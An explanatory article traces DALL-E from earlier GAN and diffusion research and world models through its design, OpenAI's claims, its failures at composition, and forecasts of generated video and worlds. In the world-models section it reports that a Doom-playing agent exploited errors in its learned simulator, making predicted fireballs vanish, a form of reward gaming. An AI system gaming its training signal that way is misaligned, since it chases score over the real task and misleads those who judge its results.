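# DALL-E as an early step toward general image and world generation: the claims and how far they have been borne out

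## Image generation and world models before 2021

DALL-E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021, generates pictures from written descriptions. Some people saw it as an early step toward machines that generate video, three-dimensional scenes and worlds that a person or robot can move around in. Others judged it by what it did at the time, which was to draw odd pictures, mix up its captions and imitate the work of human artists. The ideas behind this disagreement come from earlier research on image generation and from a largely separate line of research on world models, which predict how an environment will change.

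### Why generating data might teach a machine about the world

A generative model is trained to produce new data resembling its training data. After training on a million photographs, it should produce new images that look like photographs. OpenAI's *Generative models*, a June 2016 blog post, describes a network that turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures are noise at first, and training adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the pictures look like the training photographs.

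The post also argued that learning to generate images could teach a model about the world, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs, takes up about 200 gigabytes at modest resolution, while a typical generative model of the time had about 100 megabytes of parameters. The model could not store the photographs, so it had to learn regularities that let it produce similar ones. OpenAI expected models to learn simple regularities first, such as neighboring pixels tending to share a color. Later they might learn kinds of objects, how objects are usually arranged and how they change over time in video. In the long run, OpenAI wrote, such training would "endow the computer with an understanding of the world."

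Feynman's line makes creation a requirement for understanding, but OpenAI's argument needed the converse, that whatever can create must also understand. Only the compression argument supports the converse, and it is incomplete because compression favors regularities that account for a lot of data, which may not be the ones that matter to people. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) found that most of the information in their image generator described details too fine for people to notice.

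### Pictures from captions, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the sharpest generated pictures came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has two networks. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator receives both real and generated pictures and tries to tell them apart. Whenever the discriminator finds a difference, training changes the generator to remove it.

In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) gave both the generator and the discriminator a caption. An ordinary discriminator might check only whether a picture looks real, and so accept a good picture of the wrong bird. They therefore also trained it to reject real photographs paired with the wrong captions. Their datasets were small, with 11,788 photographs of birds and 8,189 of flowers. Each photograph had five captions, such as "this small bird has a short, pointy orange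 beak and white belly." They trained the bird model on 150 categories and tested it on captions for 50 others. The best versions produced plausible 64-by-64-pixel pictures that usually matched at least part of the caption.

Birds and flowers are an easy case because each picture has one object in the middle of the frame. Reed and colleagues also tried MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that show several objects against varied backgrounds. The results looked encouraging from a distance, but up close the scenes were incoherent, with "human-like blobs" for baseball players.

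Resolution improved quickly after that. *StackGAN* (2016) reached 256 by 256 pixels by having one network draw a rough version and another sharpen it. But in *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Huang, Yu and Wang (2018) judged that all existing text-to-image models still worked badly on scenes with multiple complicated objects. Their survey opens with the same Feynman quotation as OpenAI's post, but its assessment of current systems is close to the opposite of what OpenAI hoped. They wrote that a model that draws bedrooms without distinguishing a bed from a desk "just remembers where to put some shapes and colors."

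Some common metrics did not capture this weakness. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, noted that a few models scored about as well as real photographs, or better, on such metrics. They proposed a more direct test that runs an object detector on the generated images. If the caption mentions a person holding a cell phone, the detector should find a person and a phone. No model scored close to real photographs on this test, and its ranking of the models agreed with that of human judges.

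One month before DALL-E, *Generating unseen complex scenes* (Casanova, Drozdzal and Romero-Soriano, 2020) compared five systems that draw from a layout of labeled objects instead of a caption. These systems don't have to interpret language, but even on layouts from their own training data, the best reached only about 50 percent on a measure of agreement with the requested objects. Picture quality fell noticeably when the layout combined objects that had not appeared together in training. The new combinations may not explain the whole drop, since those layouts also contained more rare objects (50 percent, against 37 percent in the easier test).

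Composition, or getting the right attributes onto the right objects in the right relations, was an unsolved problem in 2020. Researchers had mostly tried to solve it with more elaborate designs. In the DALL-E paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) asked instead whether the datasets and models had been too small.

### Tokens, latents, diffusion and CLIP

A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. In text it stands for a word or part of a word, so "hedgehog" might become "hedge" and "hog." In an image it stands for a patch. *X-LXMERT* (2020) shows why image tokens are useful. It adapted a model that could answer questions about pictures but could not generate them. For each cell of an 8-by-8 grid, the original model predicted a long list of continuous values, and small errors built up until the result hardly resembled a natural image. *X-LXMERT*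 grouped the possible values into numbered clusters, so the model only had to choose a number for each cell. With this and some other changes to the training, its pictures rivaled those of specialized GANs.

An autoregressive model produces its output one piece, or token, at a time, basing each on the ones before it. Given "the cat sat on the," it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, perhaps "mat," adds it to the text and repeats. A transformer is a type of network that can draw directly on many earlier tokens when predicting the next one, however far back they are. DALL-E is an autoregressive transformer, so it can use the third word of a caption when choosing a patch near the bottom of the picture.

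A latent is a compressed numerical description from which a decoder restores the pixels. Its individual numbers sometimes have a recognizable meaning. OpenAI's 2016 post shows faces generated by a system called InfoGAN, where changing one number turned the head and changing another moved the light.

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. Ho and colleagues took training pictures and mixed in noise over 1,000 steps, until nothing of the picture remained. At step t the picture is

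xₜ = √sₜ · x₀ + √(1 − sₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise and sₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When sₜ is 0.25, for example, each pixel keeps half its original value and gains 0.87 times a random number. The network receives xₜ and t and has to estimate ε. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, takes away a little of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and repeats this until the last step.

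Diffusion models date from 2015, but Ho and colleagues were the first to produce high-quality pictures with them. Their models used no captions, so one trained on pictures of bedrooms produced pictures of bedrooms. Generation was also slow, taking hundreds of passes through the network, until *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) cut the number to as few as 50. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, protein design and weather forecasting among the later uses of diffusion models.

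CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image but does not generate images itself. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP converts each image and each text into a list of numbers. It is trained to match images with their texts, using 32,768 pairs at a time. Training moves the lists of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart.

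CLIP can sort pet photographs without being trained as a pet classifier. The user writes "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and picks the sentence that CLIP scores as the better match for each photograph. Doing a task without specific training for it is called zero-shot. On ImageNet, CLIP chose the right label out of 1,000 for 76.2 percent of images without using any of its training examples. An earlier zero-shot system, which used far less data and computing power, reached 11.5 percent.

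The term "zero-shot" has been used in two ways, neither of which implies that a case is out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases seen in training. Reed and colleagues used it for bird categories left out of training, although the training images were all of other birds. Radford and colleagues used it for whole collections of images that CLIP had not trained on, although the 400 million internet images it had trained on included many of common subjects such as dogs.

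CLIP also bears on the 2016 argument. Radford and colleagues first trained a network on the generative task of predicting each caption word for word. Predicting only which words occurred, in any order, was three times as efficient, and matching whole captions to images was four times as efficient again. They also cited earlier work in which generative image models needed more than ten times as much computation as matching models to learn equally good representations of images. Generation was one way to learn about the visual world, but in 2021 it was not the most efficient. Matching also had weaknesses, such as CLIP's poor performance at counting objects.

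### World models: practicing inside a prediction

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. This is slow, and expensive with real robots, but an agent with a good enough model of its environment could practice inside the model instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber published on this idea in 1990, and *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied it to two video games using only the pixels on the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber as the first to make such practice work at scale from pixels.

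Their system has three parts. An encoder compresses each frame, which holds 12,288 numbers, into a latent of 32 numbers for a racing game or 64 for the shooting game Doom. A predictor then estimates the next latent. In their notation it models

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next latent z, given the current latent, the agent's action a and a running summary h of what came before. The output is a probability because a monster may or may not fire at a given moment. Finally, a very small controller picks the action from z and h. For the racing game it had 867 parameters, against more than four million in the encoder.

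Ha and Schmidhuber trained the encoder and the predictor on 10,000 recordings of random play for each game. In the racing game, the controller then practiced on the real track and averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game. Without the predictor's summary, the same kind of controller averaged 632 and wobbled on the bends.

The Doom experiment went further by training the controller entirely inside the prediction. The predictor could replace the whole game because it also estimated whether the agent would die in the next frame. The agent had to dodge fireballs for as long as it could, and an average of 750 time steps counted as success. In the real game, the trained controller survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

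In early attempts, the agent found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish in mid-air, neither of which the real game allows. A predictor is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data, and a controller that searches for high scores tends to find situations where the predictor is wrong. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature.

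| Temperature | Steps survived inside the prediction | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the predicted game never fired, and the agent learned nothing useful. It lasted 193 steps in the real game, fewer than the 210 of an agent that moves at random. Scores in the predicted game did not reliably indicate scores in the real one, so finding the best temperature required testing in the real game. Even the best agent's results varied widely, with a spread of 556 steps around an average of 1,092.

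The system was also narrow. Its encoder could not reliably preserve the number of monsters. It reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on Doom's walls but missed road tiles that mattered in the racing game, which illustrates the weakness of the compression argument. Ha and Schmidhuber expected random play to provide enough training data only for simple tasks, because in a harder game an agent has to become skilled before it sees most of the world.

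A world model has to handle time, actions and memory, which a picture generator does not need. Given the caption "a corridor with a red door," a picture generator produces one image. A world model of the same corridor has to keep producing the next moment, which depends on whether the player walks on or turns around. When the player turns back, the red door has to be there, even though the latest frames do not show it. Training on captioned pictures requires none of this. A photograph may show a ball in mid-air, but training does not penalize a model for wrongly predicting where the ball will land. Better pictures alone were therefore weak evidence that generated worlds would follow. Ha and Schmidhuber's model did have time, actions and a kind of memory, but only for a racetrack and a single room of monsters.

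## January 2021: how DALL-E worked and what OpenAI claimed for it

On January 5, 2021, OpenAI presented DALL-E together with CLIP. *DALL·E: Creating images from text* (2021) described DALL-E as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the year before. Like GPT-3, DALL-E is autoregressive, but its sequence starts with a caption and continues with an image.

Aditya Ramesh, who led the project, told VentureBeat (2023) that the team chose captions because people can write a sentence about any situation, including impossible ones. The team wanted to know whether a model that had learned to draw from text well enough could extrapolate in the same way.

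### Turning a picture into 1,024 tokens

A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. Image GPT, an earlier OpenAI model, predicted pictures pixel by pixel. Ramesh and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing this with DALL-E. Long sequences of pixels need an enormous amount of memory. Training on them also rewards a model mainly for predicting how neighboring pixels relate, and much less for the larger structure that makes an object recognizable. The 2016 compression argument had the same weakness. The team therefore discarded much of the detail before passing the picture to the transformer.

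OpenAI used a discrete autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on pictures without captions. The encoder divides a picture into a 32-by-32 grid and assigns each cell one of 8,192 codes. The decoder turns the codes back into pixels. Each code covers a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, although it can also affect surrounding pixels. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstructed picture resembles the original.

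Networks learn through many small adjustments, but a choice between two codes cannot change by a small amount. Ramesh and colleagues therefore let the encoder output a weighted mixture of codes at first. They then gradually lowered a temperature setting, which pushed each mixture toward a single code.

The grid has 1,024 cells, so the transformer has 192 times fewer items to predict than it would with raw pixel values. Each code takes 13 bits, so a whole picture takes 1,664 bytes, about the size of 280 words of English text. Pictures rebuilt from the codes usually kept their main features, but a cat's fur could lose its texture, and the writing on a storefront could become distorted. DALL-E's pictures are subject to the same losses because the same decoder produces them.

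### The training objective

The second network is the 12-billion-parameter transformer. Each training example consists of up to 256 text tokens, from a vocabulary of 16,384, followed by the 1,024 image tokens. When the transformer predicts an image token, it can use the entire caption but only some of the earlier image tokens, such as those in the same row or column.

Ramesh and colleagues wrote the objective for the whole system as a lower bound on the probability of a picture x and its caption y:

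ln p(x, y) ≥ E[ ln p(x | y, z) − β · D( q(y, z | x), p(y, z) ) ]

Here z is the grid of image tokens, q is the encoder, and E is an average over the grids that the encoder might produce for x. The first term is high when the decoder restores the picture well. D measures the difference between two probability distributions, and it is small when the transformer's predictions, p(y, z), fit the captions and image tokens in the data. The number β sets the weight of that difference. The inequality is only guaranteed when β is 1, but the team used 6.6 for the autoencoder because it gave better restored pictures.

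In early experiments, training all the networks jointly worked no better than training them in two stages. The team therefore trained the autoencoder first, treating all 8,192 codes as equally likely, then froze it and trained the transformer.

In the second stage, the objective comes down to predicting the next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the correct token. A blind guess among 8,192 image tokens costs 9.01, and a prediction that gives the correct token a 10 percent chance costs 2.30. Training minimizes

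L = 1/8 · (average text penalty) + 7/8 · (average image penalty)

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood because it makes the training data as probable as possible under the model. Here, the team gave images seven times the weight of text because they mainly wanted to model images.

OpenAI collected 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet, including pairs from Wikipedia and part of a large collection of Flickr photographs. It filtered out captions that were very short, not in English, or boilerplate such as "photographed on" followed by a date. The BBC's *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu* gave the number of training images as 12 billion, apparently a confusion with the number of parameters.

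Training took 430,000 updates with 1,024 pairs each, or about 440 million examples, so the transformer went through each pair fewer than two times on average. As grids of codes, the 250 million pictures would fill about 416 gigabytes, against 24 gigabytes for the parameters. That ratio is 17 to 1, compared with about 2,000 to 1 in OpenAI's 2016 example, so the argument that the model has no room to store its data is weaker for DALL-E. Ramesh and colleagues offer better evidence that it learned general regularities. They held back about 606,000 pictures from training and found no sign that DALL-E did well only on the pictures it had trained on.

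### From one caption to 32 pictures

One of the paper's captions, "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog," has 13 words. If "hedgehog" becomes two tokens and every other word becomes one, the caption takes up 14 of the 256 text positions. Special padding tokens fill the other 242.

Position 257 is the top left patch of the picture. The transformer gives a probability to each of the 8,192 image tokens, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for position 258. The top row is complete after 32 tokens and the whole grid after 1,024. The decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Because the tokens are picked at random, the same caption gives a different picture each time. Early tokens also constrain later ones, so if the upper rows show the hedgehog's head on the left, the sweater has to go underneath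 it.

For each caption in the announcement's interactive examples, OpenAI generated 512 pictures and displayed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. It chose only the thumbnails and standalone pictures by hand.

This was still a strong selection, because readers saw only the top 6 percent. If DALL-E got a caption right once in 20 attempts, about 26 of the 512 pictures would be right, and they would fill most of the 32 places if CLIP ranked them all first. The examples therefore show what DALL-E could produce with many attempts and good ranking, not how often it succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged that selection could have a "dramatic impact on sample quality." In the paper's measurements, picture quality kept improving up to 32 candidates, and further candidates added less. Selection also works only for errors that CLIP can detect, and CLIP was poor at counting.

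### Results against earlier systems

Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, a leading GAN, on 1,000 captions from MS COCO. DF-GAN had trained on that collection, while DALL-E had not trained on its captions. Five paid workers compared the two pictures for each caption, and the majority found DALL-E's more realistic in 90.0 percent of cases and a better match for the caption in 93.3 percent.

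CLIP chose DALL-E's entry from 512 candidates, so the result depends on both models. About 21 percent of the MS COCO test pictures were also in DALL-E's training data, though without their MS COCO captions. The team repeated its automatic measurements without those pictures, and the results hardly changed.

The automatic measurements were less one-sided than the human votes. One common score compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. On MS COCO, DALL-E came within 2 points of the best earlier system. Slightly blurring both the real and the generated pictures put it about 6 points ahead, which fits the explanation that the autoencoder had lost fine detail. On bird photographs, it was nearly 40 points behind the leading system. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model would do worse on such specialized collections and suggested further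 training on them as a remedy.

The comparison supports the paper's hypothesis that small datasets and models had limited progress in the field, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because DALL-E differed from DF-GAN in size, data and design. It is also a weak test of composition. A typical caption was "a man walks across a street with a stop sign in the foreground," and a picture can be judged better on such a caption without getting every relation right.

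### The comparison with a 3D rendering engine

OpenAI's most far-reaching claim was that DALL-E gave users "access to a subset of the capabilities of a 3D rendering engine" through ordinary language, "with varying degrees of reliability." A rendering engine is the software that draws scenes in a video game. It stores the shape and position of every object and calculates how the scene looks from a given viewpoint. In OpenAI's examples, captions controlled the viewpoint, lighting and style of a scene and, to a limited extent, the number and arrangement of objects.

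To test this further, OpenAI had DALL-E draw the head of a well-known figure from a series of equally spaced angles. Played in order, the pictures formed a smooth animation of the head turning. This was the example in the announcement that came closest to video and three-dimensional scenes. It suggests that DALL-E had learned how a head's appearance changes with the viewing angle.

However, DALL-E did not have to predict any motion, because OpenAI specified the angle for each picture. Using a famous head probably helped too, since the internet has photographs of famous people from many angles. An invented object, such as an avocado armchair, would have been a harder test. A rendering engine draws every view of the chair from the same stored shape, but DALL-E stores no shape, so two of its pictures might show different chairs.

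OpenAI also found that DALL-E could apply some optical distortions, such as the view through a fisheye lens, which led the company to try reflections. It included examples of reflections in the announcement but did not list them among the abilities that DALL-E shared with a rendering engine.

OpenAI reported that DALL-E could often fill in details that a caption left out, and considered it more convenient in this respect than a rendering engine, which needs complete instructions. For "a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise," DALL-E may have to add a shadow that the caption does not mention, and the shadow depends on which way the animal faces. It would learn to do this from its training data, because low sun and long shadows occur together in photographs. A model can learn that pattern without calculating how light travels. Pictures of ordinary sunrises cannot show whether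 DALL-E did more than reproduce the pattern, so one would have to check its shadows under unusual lighting.

OpenAI reported that DALL-E's knowledge of geography was "surprisingly precise in some ways and flawed in others." One early viewer noticed that most countries' stadiums looked generic, while China's were recognizable as the Bird's Nest from the Beijing Olympics. One would expect this from a model that learns from whatever people photograph most. OpenAI also showed how DALL-E drew things that have changed over time.

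### Skills that OpenAI had not planned

Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E could edit pictures, though they had not trained it to. They gave it the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom" and the top 15 rows of the token grid from a photograph of a cat. DALL-E generated the remaining 17 rows, which showed a sketch of a similar cat. Other captions produced the cat upside down, in close-up, with sunglasses or on a postage stamp. Earlier researchers had built separate systems for such transformations.

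The paper describes this skill as rudimentary and reliable only to a limited degree. Adding sunglasses or a bow tie requires finding the right part of the animal's body. Changing only the animal's color requires separating it from the background, and OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (copy archived in November 2021), rates these color changes as less reliable. OpenAI did not plan this skill, but the model may well have learned it from the training data. Some of the captions that worked asked for a "2 panel image," and the internet has plenty of pictures that show two versions of the same thing.

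The editing results led OpenAI to try DALL-E on Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test made of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a pattern with the bottom right piece missing, and the test-taker has to work out what belongs there. The format suited DALL-E, which fills in a picture from top left to bottom right and can complete any rectangle that reaches the bottom right corner. OpenAI reported results for four of the test's puzzle sets.

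| Set | Examples of what the puzzles require | DALL-E's results |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Continuing a simple pattern, basic geometry | Often correct |
| D | Recognizing reordered shapes, combining shapes by logical rules | Sometimes correct |
| E | The hardest puzzles for DALL-E | Almost none correct |

OpenAI then inverted the colors of the puzzles, which left their logic unchanged, but DALL-E generally did worse. OpenAI concluded that the model's abilities "may be brittle in unexpected ways." A system that had worked out a puzzle's rule should be able to apply it in any colors, so at least some of the correct answers probably depended on the puzzles looking like familiar pictures. The success on sets B and C was still notable for a model trained only to continue captions with pictures. Researchers returned to solving visual problems by generating images in 2025 and 2026, with much stronger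 models.

### Where the captions failed

OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E had trouble with composition. Its example was "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants." Only one of the 24 ways to match the four colors to the four pieces of clothing is right. OpenAI reported that DALL-E had some control over a small number of objects, but that with more objects it tended to mix up the colors and "the success rate decreases sharply." Rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures.

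The hedgehog in the Christmas sweater shows the same fault. Sometimes DALL-E put both animals in sweaters, and sometimes it drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. When asked to combine a snail with a faucet, it might draw the two side by side. It failed more often at drawing long pieces of text than short ones, and clothes described as "navy" could come out light blue or nearly black.

Repeating the caption in different words made the results more consistent, and adding "professional high quality" before "illustration" sometimes improved the picture. These workarounds are a sign of the problem, since neither adds anything about what the picture should contain.

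People outside OpenAI could check little of this, because the public demonstration only let them change words in OpenAI's captions by choosing from lists. OpenAI agreed to run four captions by CNN's reporters for the article *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*. The pandas eating cotton candy came out well, and the Empire State Building at sunset was roughly recognizable. Only one of the boats that CNN received had a very clear "happy birthday" on it, and many pictures of a flamingo playing tennis with a cat looked strange. Ramesh told CNN that DALL-E was "kind of brittle at some things." The failures were the kinds that OpenAI had described, though four captions are too few to establish a success rate.

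Mark Riedl, who studies AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology and also spoke to CNN, used the lists to request something he expected to be rare in the training data, a shrimp in pajamas flying a kite. The pictures were fuzzier than those of the announcement's best-known example, a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) had presented the radish as a concept that would never have appeared in DALL-E's training data. Riedl guessed that the internet contains a surprising number of cartoon vegetables. Both may be right, since the full combination could be new even if vegetables with arms and legs are common. In that case, the radish is a much smaller step beyond the training data than it seems.

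Felix Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, thought critics viewed composition too narrowly. In *Why composition is DALL-E's strength, not its weakness*, Hill pointed out that words do not combine by a fixed rule. A wine hangover is a hangover caused by wine, for example, but a college town is a town with a college in it. People work out such phrases from what they know about the world, and DALL-E often appeared to do something similar. Asked for a hedgehog made of lettuce, it drew a single animal with the ends of the leaves in place of spikes.

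Hill agreed that DALL-E was much worse at drawing a green cube on a red cube on a blue cube. Many different pictures can blend two ideas well, but only one arrangement of the cubes is correct, so the lettuce hedgehog does not show that a model can follow such precise instructions. Researchers began testing that ability more systematically in 2022.

Hill thought DALL-E failed because it had only a large collection of unrelated photographs to learn from, whereas children learn to arrange objects by handling them. Its implicit world model would therefore lack "insight into physical constraints, motion, forces." Hill did not regard this as a permanent limit of neural networks, and he suggested remedies including letting a model interact with its surroundings and giving it a better memory.

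### Would pictures make models understand more?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote in his launch statement, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP*, that a long-term objective of AI was to build networks that learn from both text and images "in order to better understand the world." He wrote that DALL-E and CLIP brought OpenAI closer to this goal. He told Axios that "the world isn't just built on text."

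Sutskever gave his reasons in *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI's co-founder on building multimodal AI models*, an essay about his expectations for 2021. He considered text an incomplete source of information because people live in a visual world. He thought a model that learned from something closer to human experience should form concepts in a more human way, and he hoped that seeing many images would also help it understand text. He called this "an aspiration" that had "yet to be proven." In these statements he was writing about understanding, and he did not predict generated video or worlds.

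DALL-E did not test that hope. A test would compare how well two language models answer questions about text when they differ only in whether they were trained on images. Ramesh and colleagues gave text only an eighth of the weight in training, and they evaluated only the pictures. DALL-E did provide evidence for the narrower claim that the method behind GPT-3 also works for images.

In the days after the announcement, readers argued online about whether this approach could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One asked how close OpenAI would come if it trained the same kind of model on all the text, images, audio and video on the internet. Another answered that the extra media would add little because text already contains everything needed for intelligent thought, citing as evidence that deafblind people can be highly competent without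 ever seeing a picture.

The first reader replied that deafblind people still learn about space and cause and effect through touch and movement, and that evolution may have built some of this knowledge into their brains. High-quality text might also run out, in which case developers would need other data. The skeptic doubted that text would run out, because larger models need less additional data than one might expect, and argued that a model learns far less from a megabyte of pixels than from a megabyte of text.

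The point about deafblind people is a good argument against the view that intelligence requires sight, but it doesn't show that text is enough, since no person learns from text alone. DALL-E's design partly supports the skeptic's point about pixels. Its encoder reduced each picture from 196,608 bytes to 1,664 and usually kept it recognizable, so most of those bytes carried little that people would miss. But the same step weakens the objection, because a model trained on the compressed version doesn't have to learn the discarded detail. Both sides agreed that a model needs images if it is to draw. They disagreed about whether images would improve its reasoning in general, which DALL-E's results could not settle.

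Some reactions were more practical. One reader expected larger versions of such pictures to replace stock photographs and icons. Another proposed connecting DALL-E to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, to illustrate every scene. This reader thought more complex AI-generated games would soon follow.

A reply to that proposal objected that the details needed for a picture could be anywhere in the story. If the latest line is "He picks up the rock," DALL-E could draw a man and a rock, but the player expects a particular man, who may have become a knight two chapters ago and since had his hair turned into worms by a curse. DALL-E accepts only 256 text tokens and retains nothing from one picture to the next. The reply concluded that an illustrator would need a lasting memory and a model of the story's world. It suggested training a system to generate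 film frames from subtitles, since films provide a great deal of data in which the same people and places recur.

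## 2022: the forecast of generated worlds and the criticism of present uses

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on April 6, 2022. It used a diffusion model guided by CLIP to generate images 1,024 pixels on each side, up from 256 for the first DALL-E. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, people who compared the two models preferred the new one for realism in 88.8 percent of cases and for matching the caption in 71.7 percent. Interest grew quickly in what generated images might lead to and in how they were already affecting artists, the people depicted and trust in images.

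### Thompson's forecast

Ben Thompson, an analyst of technology companies, set out the forecast the following week in Stratechery's *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content*. His subject was the metaverse, a name from science fiction for virtual worlds that many people share. The argument has five steps:

1. Games went from text to images, then to moving figures and 3D. Social media went from text to images to video.
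2. Machine learning models had started down the same path, with text from GPT-3 and pictures from DALL-E.
3. Generated video should therefore come next, and responsive 3D environments after that. Thompson expected video to take "several years" because it is a much harder problem than pictures, and he thought 3D harder still.
4. Once a model exists, each new piece of content costs practically nothing.
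5. The expense of artwork keeps virtual worlds small and predictable. Generated worlds could be larger, and they could adapt to each visitor.

Thompson placed the resulting metaverse in "the very long run."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *DALL•E 2*, a blog post from launch day, that the model seemed to "understand" concepts and their relations (his quotation marks). He also saw in it a new kind of computer interface, where people say what they want and the computer does it, and he thought this might in time lead to an "AI office worker." The post does not mention video or 3D worlds.

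On its launch page, the company gave a scientific reason for the work, saying that DALL-E 2 "helps us understand how advanced AI systems see and understand our world." It went further in the launch video, which Thompson quoted, saying that a generated image can help show "whether the system understands us, or is just repeating what it's been taught."

Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022) reported that DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a cat with eight legs or a big mouse chasing a small lion. Such errors suggest that the model can draw animals with their usual number of legs and at their usual sizes even when the caption asks for something else. A correct picture is harder to interpret, because a model might produce a koala dunking a basketball either by understanding the request or by blending familiar pictures of koalas and of basketball. Ilya Sutskever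 restated his goal from 2021, telling Axios that neural networks "need to master the visual world," but gave no dates.

### How well the argument holds up

Thompson's history is accurate, but the order has an ordinary explanation. Computers could handle text before pictures, and pictures before video, because text takes the least memory and bandwidth and video takes the most. A similar constraint applies to models. The first DALL-E used 1,024 tokens for a picture. At that rate, ten seconds of video at 24 frames per second would need about 246,000 tokens, although a good encoder can use far fewer because neighboring frames are so alike.

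A responsive world also has to generate its frames in real time. In Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, the journalist Casey Newton described waiting about 15 seconds for ten pictures. Even averaged to one picture every 1.5 seconds, that is 36 times too slow for 24 frames per second. These constraints are a better reason than the history of games to expect video before responsive worlds.

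The weak step in the argument is the assumption that media will arrive in the same order for models as they did for people. Altman's post contains a good argument against it. Altman wrote that a decade earlier, the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and perhaps someday creative work, but that the order now seemed to be reversed. How hard a task is for people had turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it would be for machines.

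Machine learning had not started with text, either. The investor Nathan Benaich told VentureBeat that GANs were beginning to generate images in 2014 and that DeepMind's WaveNet was beginning to generate audio in 2016. Ha and Schmidhuber had an agent playing inside a generated version of Doom in 2018, two years before GPT-3. Thompson's order holds only if one dates each medium from the first general model that impressed the public. That is a reasonable method, but in April 2022 it gave him only two cases, text and pictures, from which to project the rest of the sequence.

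The argument also leaves out actions and memory, which a responsive world needs and DALL-E 2's single pictures did not test.

Within days, Dan Hon (2022) disputed the claim about cost in *A Method for Efficient Exploration of Search Space*, a newsletter reply to Thompson. He agreed that content would become much cheaper but objected to calling the cost zero, since someone still pays for it somewhere else. OpenAI soon offered 115 generations for $15, or about 13 cents each (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). That is very little for an illustration, but a generated world would have been expensive. At one paid generation per frame, an hour of video at 24 frames per second would have cost more than $11,000.

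Hon added that when a tool returns more pictures than anyone can look through, finding the right one becomes the main task, and suggested that someone might train a second model to search the results. OpenAI had already used CLIP in much this way for the first DALL-E.

### When the predicted steps arrived

Thompson returned to the forecast in February 2024, after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora. In Stratechery's *Sora, Groq, and Virtual Reality*, he called his estimate of "several years" "incredibly pessimistic." People had used Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make video within a few months of the 2022 essay, and Sora came 22 months after it.

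Aditya Ramesh told VentureBeat that he, too, was surprised by how quickly the technology became useful to consumers, though he had known it would. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, had made a more accurate prediction about images. In 2016, he told a journalist that within a few years people would be able to describe any image and have AI produce it.

In 2024 Thompson still saw obstacles to generated virtual reality. He assumed that Sora was expensive to run, and he thought generation had to become much faster, perhaps with specialized chips such as Groq's. He also doubted that a model trained to predict pixels could replace the calculations engineers use to study airflow around a wing. Progress came first on speed. In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through in real time.

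| Step | Thompson in April 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generated video | In "several years" | Early clips within months, Sora in February 2024 |
| Responsive 3D environments | Later than video | Genie 3 in August 2025 |
| Content at zero marginal cost | Already true of text and images | Pictures became cheap, but video remained expensive to provide |
| A metaverse of generated environments | "In the very long run" | Undecided |

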